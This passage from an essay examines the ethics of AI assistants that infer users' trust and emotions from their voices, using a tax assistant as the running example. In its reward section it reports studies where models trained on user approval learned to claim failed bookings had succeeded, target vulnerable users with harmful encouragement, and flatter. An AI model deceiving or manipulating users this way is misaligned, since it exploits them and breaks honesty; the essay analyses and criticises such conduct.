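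The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The reported p-value for privacy, 0.0002, is consistent with an analysis that treated four answers from each of 64 people as 256 independent answers. If each person had given nearly the same rating every time, the appropriate p-value would be closer to 0.06. The result is a reason to test contracts with real sensors, as Reynolds and Picard recommended, but a company can't rely on it to show that a contract makes sensing acceptable.

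### The conditions of consent

Consent is valid only if the user understands what they are agreeing to, agrees to something specific, is free to refuse and can withdraw later.

#### Informed

Most people know little about what a voice can reveal. *Personal information inference from voice recordings* (Kröger, Gellrich and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 683 people in the UK. Only 18.7% were at least somewhat aware that a recording can reveal information about physical and mental health, and 42.5% had never thought about whether personal information could be inferred from speech. Awareness was low even among people who had worked in computer science or IT security. Participants answered these questions after watching a short video on the subject, so some may have overstated what they knew beforehand.

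After watching the video, participants were less inclined to use voice assistants but only moderately worried about privacy. Their comments suggested that many were unconcerned because they didn't know how anyone could misuse the information. A company therefore can't take a lack of complaints as evidence of informed consent.

People who agree to an inference may not know what they are revealing, as they would if they told a secret. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) examined how 18 people felt about inferences from their own chatbot conversations. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of them were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort averaged only 1.74 for the 23 inferences in the paper's "creepy corner", compared with 4.82 for those that people found least intrusive and surprising. One participant accepted that an inference was correct but hadn't expected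 the system to be able to make it.

The sample was small and these inferences came from text, but inferences from tone could surprise people more, because they monitor their tone less closely than their words. Before asking for consent to analyse a whole conversation, the tax company could offer a demonstration. With the user's permission, it would analyse one reply, show the result, explain how often such results are wrong, and delete it. The user could then make a better-informed decision about the rest of the conversation.

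#### Specific

A tick-box for "personalisation" would cover extra explanations, a warmer voice and sales offers without telling the user which they had accepted.

How people judge emotion inference depends partly on its purpose. In *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, Roemmich and Andalibi asked US adults to judge 56 scenarios in which employers or healthcare providers inferred emotions for various purposes. One sample of 300 was nationally representative, and another of 385 consisted of people of colour, people of minority genders and people with mental illness. Participants viewed emotion inference at work more favourably when it was used to promote safety than when it was used for medical diagnosis. Roemmich and Andalibi therefore propose adding purpose to the features that the theory of contextual integrity uses to describe a flow of information.

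Participants generally judged the scenarios unfavourably, even though every scenario assumed confidentiality and consent, which suggests that consent doesn't remove people's objections to the practice. The minority sample was more concerned about privacy overall but more positive about purposes that could improve support or access to care, so an average across all users could hide both reactions. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Feeling unheard marginalized voices ring out against emotion AI* describes similar public discomfort in research by Andalibi and Ingber (2025).

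Even a precise consent agreement can't limit a voice recording to emotions about one subject. Prégent observes that when Marie accepts monitoring as a surgeon, the system also picks up her distress about her divorce. Similarly, someone who agrees to let a tax assistant listen for doubt about deductions may also be worried about a divorce. The company can restrict what it infers and does, but the recording will still contain signs of that worry.

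#### Voluntary

Users have no real choice about emotional sensing if refusing it means losing a service that could work without it. For example, an assistant can explain a tax deduction from the words of the question alone, so a company that turns away people who decline tone analysis has chosen to make that analysis a condition of the service.

With a speech-native model, the company would have to move users who refuse tone analysis to a transcript-only service. They lose little if its answers are just as accurate, but if the answers are noticeably worse, some people will accept tone analysis only to get decent advice. Typing is another option, but not for someone whose hands shake too much to use a keyboard.

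In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), a few participants said they chose text over voice because voice made them more likely to become absorbed and disclose too much. Most participants took no steps to protect their privacy during empathic conversations, which may mean that they were content or that they did not see the risk.

Pressure can also come from an employer, who might require staff to use the tax assistant for business expenses. *Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023) describes how emotion sensing can enforce the feelings that employers expect workers to display. If managers could see the trust scores, an employee might learn to sound confident about every answer, even the wrong ones.

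Voluntary consent would also affect how well trust sensing works. Roemmich and Andalibi found that people's trust in an institution's handling of sensitive information influenced their judgements, so users who distrust the tax company may be the most likely to refuse. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 users distrust the assistant. If 80% of the trusting users but only 30% of the distrustful ones agreed to tone analysis, the detector would analyse 720 trusting users and 30 distrustful ones. At 76% accuracy for each group, about 12% of its flags would be correct, compared with 26% if it analysed everyone. A company that respects refusals may therefore miss most of the distrustful users it wanted to find, but it can't fix this by making refusal harder.

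#### Revocable

A user may accept tone analysis for a simple question but want it off when they mention a debt. HRI Value Compass' *Privacy*, a guide to values in human-robot interaction, treats consent as ongoing. The tax user should be able to say "stop going by my voice" during a call and have the assistant comply immediately. The assistant should also stop using the estimates and voice baseline it already has, regardless of the rules for deleting them.

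Privacy controls only help people who can find them. In *Convenience vs. Control* (2026), a study of young people and voice assistants, participants described privacy settings that were hard to find and worried about what happened to recordings of their voices. The study recommends that companies personalise only after users explicitly opt in, and let them reverse that choice.

Withdrawing consent to trust sensing creates a further problem, because the request may itself look like distrust. If the company logs the request as "trust: low", the user has revealed an attitude by trying to keep it private. The assistant should treat the request only as an instruction to stop sensing.

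### Consent to signals outside one's control

People can consent to inferences from signals they can't control. Patients can't control their blood chemistry, for example, but they can consent to a blood test. They know what the doctor is testing for, and the test ends. Consenting to let an AI assistant analyse every "okay" for years is different, even if each analysis reveals less than a blood test would.

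Prégent similarly argues that consent can authorise particular disclosures, but that someone who accepts continuous monitoring gives up the ability to decide what to disclose on each occasion. Prégent adds that other people have a stake in this ability, since friendships and workplaces depend on everyone having some control over what they show. One person's consent therefore can't always justify continuous monitoring.

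In Prégent's view, consent may be enough where deliberate emotional expression plays only a marginal part in an activity. For example, travellers might agree to emotion analysis during a brief airport security check in return for faster screening, although the need to catch a flight makes their consent imperfect. Dinner with friends is different, because people there constantly use emotional expression to be kind or keep the peace.

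Asking about a tax deduction seems closer to the airport case, because the user wants a correct answer and has little need to hide their feelings. In a sale, however, buyers often hide their eagerness or doubt when they bargain, and a seller who could hear it anyway would have an advantage. By Prégent's test, a user could consent to tone analysis that helps the assistant explain a tax rule, but consent alone wouldn't justify using that analysis to sell a filing service.

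Someone who gives more weight to individual choice could reply that adults may give up a bargaining advantage if they wish. This reply is strong when only one user is involved, but weaker if so many people consent that anyone who refuses seems to have something to hide.

### A child, a person with dementia and a visitor

#### A child

Suppose a 14-year-old with a summer job uses a parent's account to ask about tax on wages. The parent can agree to the service on the child's behalf, but the child may want emotional privacy from the parent too. If the account page shows "trust: low" beside the child's questions, the parent learns something the child might have kept private.

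The simplest protection is to leave tone analysis off for children. An account setting is a better way to identify them than voice recognition, which would require another inference. For an older child to use the feature, both the child and a parent should have to agree. The parent's role is to protect the child from a bad decision, so the parent should be able to refuse the feature but not turn it on when the child objects.

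#### A person with dementia

Prégent suggests that reliable emotion recognition could be desirable in residential dementia care, where it might detect growing distress in people who can no longer reliably express pain or fear in words. On Prégent's account, illness has damaged these residents' ability to make their feelings known, and the technology could restore some of it. But HRI Value Compass reports that focus groups doubted whether people in nursing homes can truly give informed consent to data collection.

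A woman with early dementia who uses the tax assistant may understand the notice on Monday and not on Friday. She could agree in advance on a good day, with a relative's help, but the assistant should still stop if she later objects, even if she can't explain why. Sensing could help her more than most users because she may be unable to say that an answer confused her, but it could also harm her more because she is less likely to notice unwarranted reassurance. If she hesitates, the assistant could pause before filing anything and offer to call someone she has chosen. It shouldn't treat her hesitation as a cue to reassure her. It also shouldn't use her voice baseline to track her illness, because she never agreed to that.

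#### A visitor

Suppose the user's sister overhears the assistant's answer and says, "That can't be right." She hasn't agreed to have her voice analyzed, and the user can't agree for her. The comparison with a human listener is weakest here. A visitor who knows that an accountant is on the phone can lower her voice or keep her opinion to herself, but she has no reason to do so if she doesn't know that the assistant is listening.

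If the user's sister is visiting, the assistant might also mistake her doubt for the user's. It could tell the two voices apart by comparing them with a stored record of the user's voice, but the company would then have to collect more data about the user to protect the sister. The assistant would also have to analyse the sister's voice for long enough to rule it out. A button that the user holds down while speaking would avoid most of these problems, as long as the assistant ignored everything it heard at other times. If the sister talks over the user, the assistant can discard the tone of that reply and ask the user whether the answer made sense.

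## Calibrating trust and winning trust

When the tax assistant hears a doubtful "Okay, good" and offers to explain the rule, it may be helping the user judge the answer or trying to persuade the user to believe it. Let T be the user's confidence that an answer is right, from 0 to 1, and let R be the assistant's reliability, the share of such answers that are right. Calibration reduces the gap |T − R|, while persuasion raises T regardless of R.

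The tax assistant has R = 0.8. If a user's confidence is 0.5, calibration and persuasion both call for raising it, so reassuring that user doesn't show which aim the assistant serves. If a user's confidence is 0.95, calibration calls for lowering it to 0.8, while persuasion calls for leaving it alone or raising it further. The best test of whether a system is meant to calibrate trust or win it is therefore how it treats users who trust it too much.

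Those users can lose money. Suppose a wrong claim costs $1,000 in penalties, and an accountant charges $100 to check a deduction and would catch any mistake. A user whose trust is 0.95 skips the check because they think the expected loss without it is $50, but it is actually $200. Too little trust can also cost money. If the penalty were only $300, a user whose trust is 0.5 would pay the accountant $100 to avoid a perceived expected loss of $150, when the true expected loss is $60.

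Averages can hide the difference between calibrating trust and winning it. Suppose 70 of 100 users have a confidence of 0.95 and the other 30 have a confidence of 0.5. The average is about 0.8, which matches the assistant's reliability, although no individual user is well calibrated. Now suppose the assistant persuades all 30 doubters to raise their confidence to 0.95. The average gap between T and R falls from 0.195 to 0.15, so the company could truthfully report better calibration although it had only persuaded people. To show that it had done more than that, it would have to report results for over-trusting users separately.

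The model needs a measurement of R that doesn't come from users. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* acknowledges that it had no data on system performance and could only ask users whether they thought their trust was well calibrated. A user whose trust is at 0.95 will usually think it is.

T, the user's confidence in an answer, is also a belief, so it measures cognitive trust. There is no accuracy rate that emotional trust should match. A warm voice might leave T at 0.8 but make the user comfortable enough to let the assistant file their whole tax return. A company that tracked only T would miss this, so it also needs to look at what users do.

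### Adjusting to the trust people report

The best evidence that an assistant can calibrate users' reliance on it comes from Srinivasan and Thomason. They had people with university degrees answer school science questions with two plausible options, and doctors diagnose synthetic patients by choosing among four possible conditions. On their own, the first group got 67% right and the doctors 74%. Most of the experiments used a simulated AI whose accuracy the researchers controlled. One version was right 71% of the time and stated its confidence accurately, while another was right 64% of the time and overstated its confidence.

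For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and then made a final decision. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust from 0 to 10. Each version of the experiment had 30 science participants or 20 doctors. The analysis covered the problems on which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's.

When trust was below 5, the AI showed supporting explanations. At these moments, under-reliance fell by 13–31%, and the accuracy of final decisions rose by 10–19%. When trust was above 8, the AI showed reasons for doubt, which cut over-reliance by 10–23% and raised accuracy by 8–20%. A forced 10-second pause also reduced over-reliance.

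Giving everyone the same help worked less well. Doctors who always saw supporting explanations made less accurate decisions than doctors who never saw them. When the overconfident AI always gave reasons against its own answers, participants with high trust did worse than those who got no such reasons.

The researchers repeated the science experiment with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 30 people in each group:

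| Moments of low or high trust | Fixed behaviour | Adapts to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Under-reliance when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |

These large gains are less certain than they look. People's trust depended partly on the AI's earlier behavior, so the participants who reached low trust with the adaptive AI may have differed from those who reached it with the fixed one. Participants also learned the correct answer within seconds, whereas someone using an AI for their taxes may not learn of a mistake until an audit.

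For the simulated AI, the researchers had GPT-4o write a convincing supporting explanation for every option, including the wrong ones, so doubtful participants got an equally confident argument whether the AI was right or wrong. This helped overall because the AI was usually right and people with low trust were rejecting too many correct answers. However, a system built purely to persuade could do the same. The experiment is an example of calibration because the AI also gave people with high trust reasons to doubt it.

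Even so, the AI responded to how much users trusted it, not to whether that trust matched its reliability. A trust rating of 9 triggered a warning no matter how accurate the AI was. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and note that high trust may be less of a problem when the AI is much more accurate than the user.

### Systems that treat over-trust as an error

The idea of correcting trust in both directions is older than today's assistants. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) had 116 people inspect roads for potholes with a simulated drone. The drone could inspect automatically, but its reliability could change with the weather. The system monitored how participants relied on the drone and cued them to reconsider when their trust appeared miscalibrated. The study compared four types of cue. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human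 Trust* describes a framework of this kind, in which cues during over-trust and under-trust improved both trust and team performance.

Alzahrani tried to use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, to avoid both distrust and over-trust. The learner was a simulated person who played two games, crossing a frozen lake and sinking hidden battleships. At each turn, it could follow or ignore advice from a simulated robot. Its trust was a number from 0 to 1, and Alzahrani counted 0.40 or less as distrust and anything above 0.70 as over-trust. The learner earned 50 points for moving from either extreme into the middle band and lost 30 for leaving that band. It also earned points for good moves.

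After training, the learner spent about 79% of the lake game in the middle band and 9% in over-trust. In the battleship game, which requires longer planning, the figures were 65% and 25%.

No people took part, so these results are not evidence of how a robot could change anyone's trust. The simulated trust also had little to do with the robot's reliability. It moved up or down according to an "experience" score that Alzahrani calculated from random numbers, and the middle band was the same however good the advice was. If trust on this scale meant confidence in an answer, the rule would penalise trust of 0.8 as too high even when the assistant is right 80% of the time. The useful part is the reward, which shows that a designer can make a system lose points when trust rises too far.

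### Research that aims only to raise trust

Much of the research on detecting trust aims to increase it and leaves out reducing it when it is too high. Gauder and colleagues wanted an assistant to regain users' trust. Levitan and Hirschberg envision a system that monitors whether a user trusts it, tries to build that trust, and then listens for signs that it succeeded. They think this would be particularly important for systems that recommend products, films or music, and also mention health advice. Alzahrani penalises over-trust in the simulations, but also suggests that vocal and facial cues could help to "enhance patient confidence" in diagnoses made with AI.

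There is nothing sinister in wanting people to trust a good system, and these researchers may have assumed that the system would be good. In the Buenos Aires experiments, however, the assistant that people distrusted got half of its difficult questions wrong, so their distrust was justified. A dialogue manager that used the detector as proposed would have tried to restore trust in the worse assistant.

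The problem is harder to notice with a shopping recommender. A wrong tax answer may eventually lead to a penalty, but a customer who buys a mediocre kettle because an assistant recommended it warmly may never learn that a better one was available.

### Rewarding a system for higher trust

A company could go further and train its assistant to raise the trust estimate. Suppose the assistant can respond to doubt by explaining the rule or by repeating the answer in a warmer voice. Warmth raises the estimate by 0.10 whether or not the answer is right. An explanation raises it by 0.12 when the answer is right but lowers it by 0.10 when the answer is wrong, because the user spots the mistake. If the assistant's reliability, R, is 0.8, explaining raises the estimate by an average of 0.8 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.076, compared with 0.10 for warmth. The assistant therefore learns to repeat its answer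 warmly instead of explaining the rule. Its reliability stays at 0.8, but users lose the explanations that would have exposed its errors.

The numbers are invented, but the problem doesn't depend on them. Because the reward doesn't include R, training rewards an unearned increase in trust as much as an honest one. Admitting uncertainty would score worst, since it often lowers trust, including when trust should be lower. The assistant could also raise the estimate without changing the user's trust. For example, if the detector treats fast speech as a sign of trust, questions that invite a quick "yes" will score well.

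A company could get the same result without training a model, by testing several voices on its customers and keeping the one that gets the highest trust estimates. Sound alone may be enough to affect users' trust. Levitan and Hirschberg cite an experiment in which users preferred and trusted a dialogue system more when it adapted the rhythm and melody of its speech to theirs.

#### Models trained on approval and emotion

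No published experiment appears to have used estimates of trust from users' voices as a reward, but developers have trained models on similar signals. In the most informative test, on Meta's chatbot, Han, Chen and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025) trained a model to predict which replies would receive a heart emoji, then used its predictions as a reward alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live trial, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them than the baseline. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

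The model's replies became more cheerful. The share containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, because users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation and the model had learned to end conversations early. The model also asked about half as many follow-up questions, which a tax assistant would use to find out why someone sounded doubtful. The heart-predicting model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. The helpfulness score came from another model, so the trial doesn't establish that answers became less accurate, and the score fell only about 4% in a version that gave hearts less weight. Han and colleagues suggest trying trust as a signal in future.

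Other researchers have used a simulated user's feelings as the reward. *RLVER* (2025) trained a model on an emotion score that the simulated user updated after every reply. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) did something similar for assistants that carry out tasks, scoring positive emotion as +1 and negative emotion as −1.

*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to rewarding trust. Its simulated user was scored on negative emotion and on willingness to engage with or trust the model. The final reward weighted the two scores equally and did not include accuracy. In one set of scenes, the model had to acknowledge a mistake it had made and rebuild trust. Training raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on these scenes from −35.9 to +15.6, where 0 means the user ended up no better or worse than at the start.

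The method has a partial safeguard. Each scene sets a realistic target, and the final reward stops rising once the user reaches it, so the model gets no extra reward for building trust beyond that point. But the target depends on what outcome is plausible for the conversation, not on whether the model has become more reliable. In scenes where the model had to hold a boundary under pressure, all 15 existing models that Zhu and colleagues compared left the simulated user in a worse state than at the start. A tax assistant that tells a confident user "you should check this one" could score poorly for the same reason.

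An earlier experiment suggests that users who respond well to harmful encouragement would be most at risk. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on simulated thumbs-up ratings. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, since they couldn't see the error. In another test, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from clues about their character and encouraged them, while treating everyone else properly. The experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour, but it doesn't measure how often that happens, because the researchers scripted these users to be easy to exploit. A trust estimate would give such a model another clue about whom to target.

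#### How much of the problem comes from approval

Researchers disagree about whether approval is the main cause of sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with or flatter users when they shouldn't. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to serve users' well-being, attributes sycophancy to ratings that reward affirmation. It cites updates that OpenAI withdrew because they were too flattering.

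Two newer papers complicate this explanation. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human judgements about chatbot replies. People preferred the more agreeable reply only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, and often did so when agreement was appropriate. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured three open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

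These results are good evidence that ordinary preference data doesn't cause most sycophancy, but they are less reassuring about trust estimates. The people who judge preference data compare replies, and some of them can see that one is wrong. A trust estimate reflects the reaction of a user who asked the assistant because they didn't know the answer, so it is more like Meta's hearts.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the findings. It proves that preference training increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among high-reward replies. A company could check for this before training by having experts review the replies that produced the most trusting voices and count how many were wrong or merely soothing.

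An assistant might also become more agreeable without any training on trust. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A note such as "this user sounds doubtful" is a very short profile and might have a smaller effect, but a company should test whether it does.

#### A reward that includes the truth

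A better reward would use the outcome. Let o be 1 if an answer turns out to be right and 0 if it is wrong, and penalise the assistant by (T − o)². The average penalty is then:

(T − R)² + R(1 − R)

With R = 0.8, the penalty is 0.25 for a user whose trust is 0.5, 0.18 for one at 0.95 and 0.16 for one at 0.8. The assistant now does best by lowering the over-trusting user's trust. The formula can't be the whole reward, because an assistant that was always wrong and never believed would get a perfect score. The company would have to reward accuracy as well. It would also need to know T and, eventually, whether each answer was right, and it can't reliably learn either from a voice.

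### When a response to doubt becomes manipulation

It can be acceptable to raise a user's trust and dishonest to lower it. For example, a company that sells "expert review" might exaggerate the assistant's uncertainty to frighten a user into lowering their trust from 0.95 to 0.5. Besides passing the over-trust test, the assistant therefore has to stop at 0.8 and use acceptable means to get there.

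Philosophers differ on which means are acceptable. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that manipulation can also happen in the open. Klenk considers manipulators careless because they choose a method that works without caring whether it shows the other person the reasons they have.

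**Explaining** is the easiest response to defend, because a user who hears the rule can check it against their own payment. It becomes careless in Klenk's sense if the company selects explanations for how convincing they are. A commercial assistant that argued equally well for right and wrong answers, as the simulated AI did in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, would be careless in this sense. It might also count as hidden influence, because users wouldn't know that they would have heard an equally good case for a wrong answer, and Srinivasan and Thomason cite evidence that people tend to believe plausible explanations without examining them closely.

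Admitting uncertainty gives the user a reason to check, as long as the stated uncertainty is true. For example, an assistant might accurately say, "I get about one in five of these wrong." The same sentence would be manipulative if the assistant said it only when it had a paid review to sell.

A user learns nothing about the deduction from an assistant that sounds warmer. If the company uses warmth because it raises trust, this is wrong on Klenk's account even when the assistant announces it. On the hidden-influence account, a clear announcement might be enough to excuse it, although users could still fail to notice the effect on them. Warmth can also be used innocently, to calm an anxious person enough to follow an explanation. The company could show that this was its reason by using the same tone when the explanation is bad news.

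Making an assistant warmer may also affect what it says. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training text models to be warmer raised their rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on the original questions, and by 11 points when the user also stated a belief. A separate speech generator can make a finished answer sound warmer without changing the words, but a speech-native model produces both the words and the tone, so an instruction to sound warmer could make the answer worse.

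An apology tells the user that an earlier answer was wrong, so the assistant should apologise when it has found an error, not just because the user sounds doubtful. If the answer was right, apologising could lead the user to drop a valid deduction. If it was wrong, an apology without a correction may restore trust in an assistant that will make the same mistake again.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested a response that is hard to justify on either account. When trust was low, participants saw the message "The AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds, although the AI was doing no extra reasoning. The message did little to reduce inappropriate reliance. The researchers write in their ethics discussion that nobody should use trust modelling to misrepresent what an AI believes, which seems to rule out a message like this in a real product.

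Klenk's account seems more useful for designing an assistant. Under the hidden-influence account, a company could answer most objections by disclosing what it does. Klenk's account requires the company to care whether users can see the reasons for and against an answer, so its assistant would sometimes have to talk users out of trusting it. The account may be too broad, since it could count a pleasant default voice as manipulative. But a voice that is equally pleasant to everyone is easier to defend than one that becomes warmer when a user begins to doubt.

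### How adaptation could protect users

The strongest case for sensing trust is that it could help a user with a trust score of 0.95 who is about to file a tax return with a mistake in it. A human adviser who saw a client agreeing too readily might say, "Don't take my word for this one." Srinivasan and Thomason's results suggest that an AI can usefully give such warnings when a user is too trusting, and that warning everyone constantly is not a good substitute. Refusing to adapt would leave some people relying on wrong answers they might otherwise have questioned.

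The voice is poorly suited to finding people whose trust is misplaced, because they may say "Great!" in the same way as people whose trust is justified. When Srinivasan and Thomason estimated trust from the AI's and the participant's past performance instead of asking, their best method correlated with people's ratings at only 0.51. Detectors that use the voice also have high error rates, and developers have designed them mainly to find distrust. In the Buenos Aires recordings, "trust" meant talking to an assistant that made no mistakes, so a model trained on them has no examples of misplaced trust to learn from.

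Giving reasons only to some users may also be unfair. If the assistant explains its advice when it detects doubt in a user's voice, a polite or cheerful person may hear fewer reasons than someone who sounds suspicious, even though both face the same penalty for a wrong tax claim. Srinivasan and Thomason accept that selective transparency won't suit every setting. For tax advice, the assistant could tell every user about any serious uncertainty and use its estimate of trust only to decide how much more to say.

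Protecting users who trust the assistant too much can cost the company money, because some of them will take their tax returns to an accountant instead. A company that says it calibrates trust should therefore be able to produce records of the assistant doing so even when the company lost money as a result. An auditor could have volunteers express complete confidence in answers the company knows to be doubtful, and count how often the assistant tells them to check those answers.

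## Whether calibration needs the voice

Suppose the tax company passes that audit because its assistant warns users who trust it too much. The company still hasn't shown that it needs to analyse their voices. The case against doing so is an argument from necessity:

1. The aim of sensing trust is for users to accept the assistant's right answers and check its wrong ones.
2. Analysing voices for trust is more intrusive than other ways of pursuing that aim.
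3. A more intrusive signal is justified only if it adds something useful that less intrusive means can't supply.
4. The voice adds nothing useful that less intrusive means can't supply.
5. The company therefore shouldn't analyse users' voices for trust.

### Reliance or emotional trust as the target

On this argument, the target of calibration is reliance, because people lose money through what they do. A user who checks a doubtful deduction avoids the penalty whether they feel uneasy or secure about the assistant.

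Higher trust also does not always go with better decisions. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which, when an AI was wrong, people performed best in the conditions they trusted least. In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, Carter, Loft and Visser (2023) had students identify ships with help from a talking assistant. Students' trust ratings correlated at only 0.36 with how well they told its good advice from its bad. The correlation was zero among students whose assistant varied its tone at random.

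However, an uneasy user may leave out facts the assistant needs, such as cash income, or give up a service that would have helped. Feelings may also give an earlier warning than reliance, which is visible only once the user has acted. Li (2023), in *Measure and Manage Trust in Human-AI Conversations*, argues that surveys and behaviour often miss the emotional side of trust, which tone of voice may convey. For a therapy chatbot, helping users feel secure is also part of the service's purpose.

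A tax company can directly change how much users rely on its advice by adding a check before filing, whatever they feel. Reliance is therefore a better target than emotional trust for a tax assistant, though not for every assistant.

### Intrusion and interruption

Voice analysis reveals more personal information than the alternatives, since it may need a baseline of the user's voice and can pick up illness or a visitor's opinion. But it interrupts the user less than asking questions does. In Li's experiment, participants answered six spoken questions and a 12-item survey after each of 12 tasks. Someone filing a tax return might reasonably prefer an assistant that analyzed their tone to one that asked so many questions.

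That preference is a fair objection to the third premise if the user really has a choice. The premise is more convincing as a limit on what a company may do by default than as a ban on a feature that informed users switch on.

| Means | What it measures | Main cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | The trust a user is willing to report | Interruptions |
| Watching decisions | Reliance | A record of what they accepted and checked |
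| Reading the words | Attitudes that the wording suggests | An inference they may not know about |
| Stating confidence to everyone | Nothing about the user | Extra listening, and perhaps needless doubt |
| Analysing the voice | How the user sounds | Exposure of things they didn't mean to reveal |

### Asking the user

Srinivasan and Thomason achieved their gains by asking people to rate their trust. Repeated ratings would be tiresome in a real conversation. Li, Alsaid and colleagues (2020) also consider surveys poorly suited to interactions that change from moment to moment. In *Towards a Conversational Measure of Trust*, they propose open-ended questions that don't suggest an answer. The tax assistant might ask, "How did you find that explanation?" Unlike a slow "okay", the reply could reveal whether the user doubts the assistant, the tax rules or their own understanding.

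Polite users may still hide their doubts when asked, and users who trust the assistant too much will sincerely say that all is well. The company can interrupt users less by asking only before a step with consequences, such as filing.

### Watching what the user does

Okamura and Yamada's drone system detected misplaced trust from behaviour. Li sets out the test. Let P_A be the probability that the AI gets a task right, P_H the probability that the user would get it right alone, and P̂_A the user's estimate of P_A. Then:

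- Over-trust: P̂_A > P_H > P_A
- Under-trust: P̂_A < P_H < P_A

Suppose the assistant gets 50% of hard deduction questions right and a particular user would get 60% right alone. If the user keeps accepting its answers to these questions, the system can infer, without measuring how they feel, that they probably overestimate its accuracy relative to their own.

The test is deliberately limited to comparing the assistant's accuracy with the user's own. Suppose the assistant is right 80% of the time and the user would be right 60% of the time. A user who thinks the assistant is right 95% of the time doesn't count as over-trusting, because accepting its answer is still better than relying on their own. But that user may skip an accountant who would have caught the assistant's mistake.

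Behaviour also depends on more than trust, and the software can't detect some of it, such as a phone call to an accountant. Li notes that behavioural measures are often specific to one task. There is also little experience of acting on these measures. In *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026) review 101 papers. They describe models that estimate trust from performance during a task, but report that designers seldom use models of human trust to change a robot's behaviour.

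### Reading trust from the words

*VizTrust* (Wang, Tulk Jesso and colleagues, 2025) scores a user's trust from text after every message and was built for people who design chatbots. Six language-model agents read the transcript. Four each rate one kind of trust from 1 to 7 and give their evidence, a fifth questions them in turn, and the sixth organises the results for a dashboard.

| Trust in the chatbot's | Meaning | Examples of what the agent looks for |
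|---|---|---|
| Competence | It has the skill to do the task | Accepting advice, asking follow-up questions |
| Integrity | It is honest, including about its limits | Doubting sources, asking for verification |
| Benevolence | It acts in the user's interest | Sharing feelings, seeking guidance |
| Predictability | It behaves consistently | Mentioning good past experiences |

The dashboard also tracks the length, informativeness, politeness and emotional tone of messages. In an illustrative case study, a stressed engineer called Alex tries a therapy chatbot that keeps offering generic tips. The competence score falls sharply between the third and fifth turns, and by the seventh all four scores are low. A designer could use these scores to find the replies that went wrong, which a survey at the end might miss.

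Wang and colleagues report no comparison between these scores and users' own ratings, so the case study doesn't show whether the scores are accurate. An example in their appendix gives some reason to doubt them, because the integrity agent lists the user's tolerance of the chatbot's limitations as evidence of low trust, when tolerance would more naturally suggest the opposite. A tax user who asks "Which rule says that?" could likewise be showing interest in the assistant's expertise or doubting its honesty. *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (2025), a pilot in which a model judged trust between a professor and a student, had a more basic problem. The researchers realised during the analysis that one of their questions didn't specify who was trusting whom.

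#### Whether text removes the ethical problem

Working from text is less intrusive than working from voice. The company needs no voice baseline, and a transcript doesn't preserve an accent or a hoarse throat. People also have more control over their words than over their tone. This advantage is smaller with VizTrust, which counts hedges and tracks message length, because users may not think of these as signs of trust.

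Inferring trust from text still raises problems of disclosure, consent and purpose. VizTrust keeps its dashboard blank until a test user ends the conversation, so that users don't tailor their replies to it. That is reasonable in a study with volunteers, but a live service that did the same without telling users would be sensing covertly. In Communications of the ACM's *AIs Capture Trust Cues*, Wang suggests that AI tutors could adjust their explanations and tone when a student's trust wavers. Such adjustments could win trust that the tutor doesn't deserve, as they could with a voice detector. Wang and colleagues plan to add voice, demographic information and interaction history, which would bring back much of the intrusion that text avoids.

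### Stating confidence to everyone

An assistant can also help users without estimating their trust, by telling everyone how likely each answer is to be right. These estimates are well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers rated 80% likely to be right are correct.

Carter and colleagues' assistant used intonation to help students judge its advice, without sensing anything about the students. It identified 96 ships and was right about half of them. In one version, its intonation fell when it was right and rose, as in a question, when it was wrong. The other versions used a monotone or random inflections. The researchers measured how well students accepted good advice and rejected bad advice using d′, a statistic that is 0 when people can't tell the two apart. Students averaged 4.54 with the informative voice, 2.06 with the monotone and 2.16 with the random inflections.

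The conditions were unusually favourable because the informative voice always signalled its errors accurately, students had practised recognising its inflections, and they received feedback after every ship. No tax assistant can identify exactly which of its answers are wrong. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reviews research showing that models are less accurate when they express certainty in English. A company would therefore have to base its confidence statements on measured accuracy, not on how sure the model sounds.

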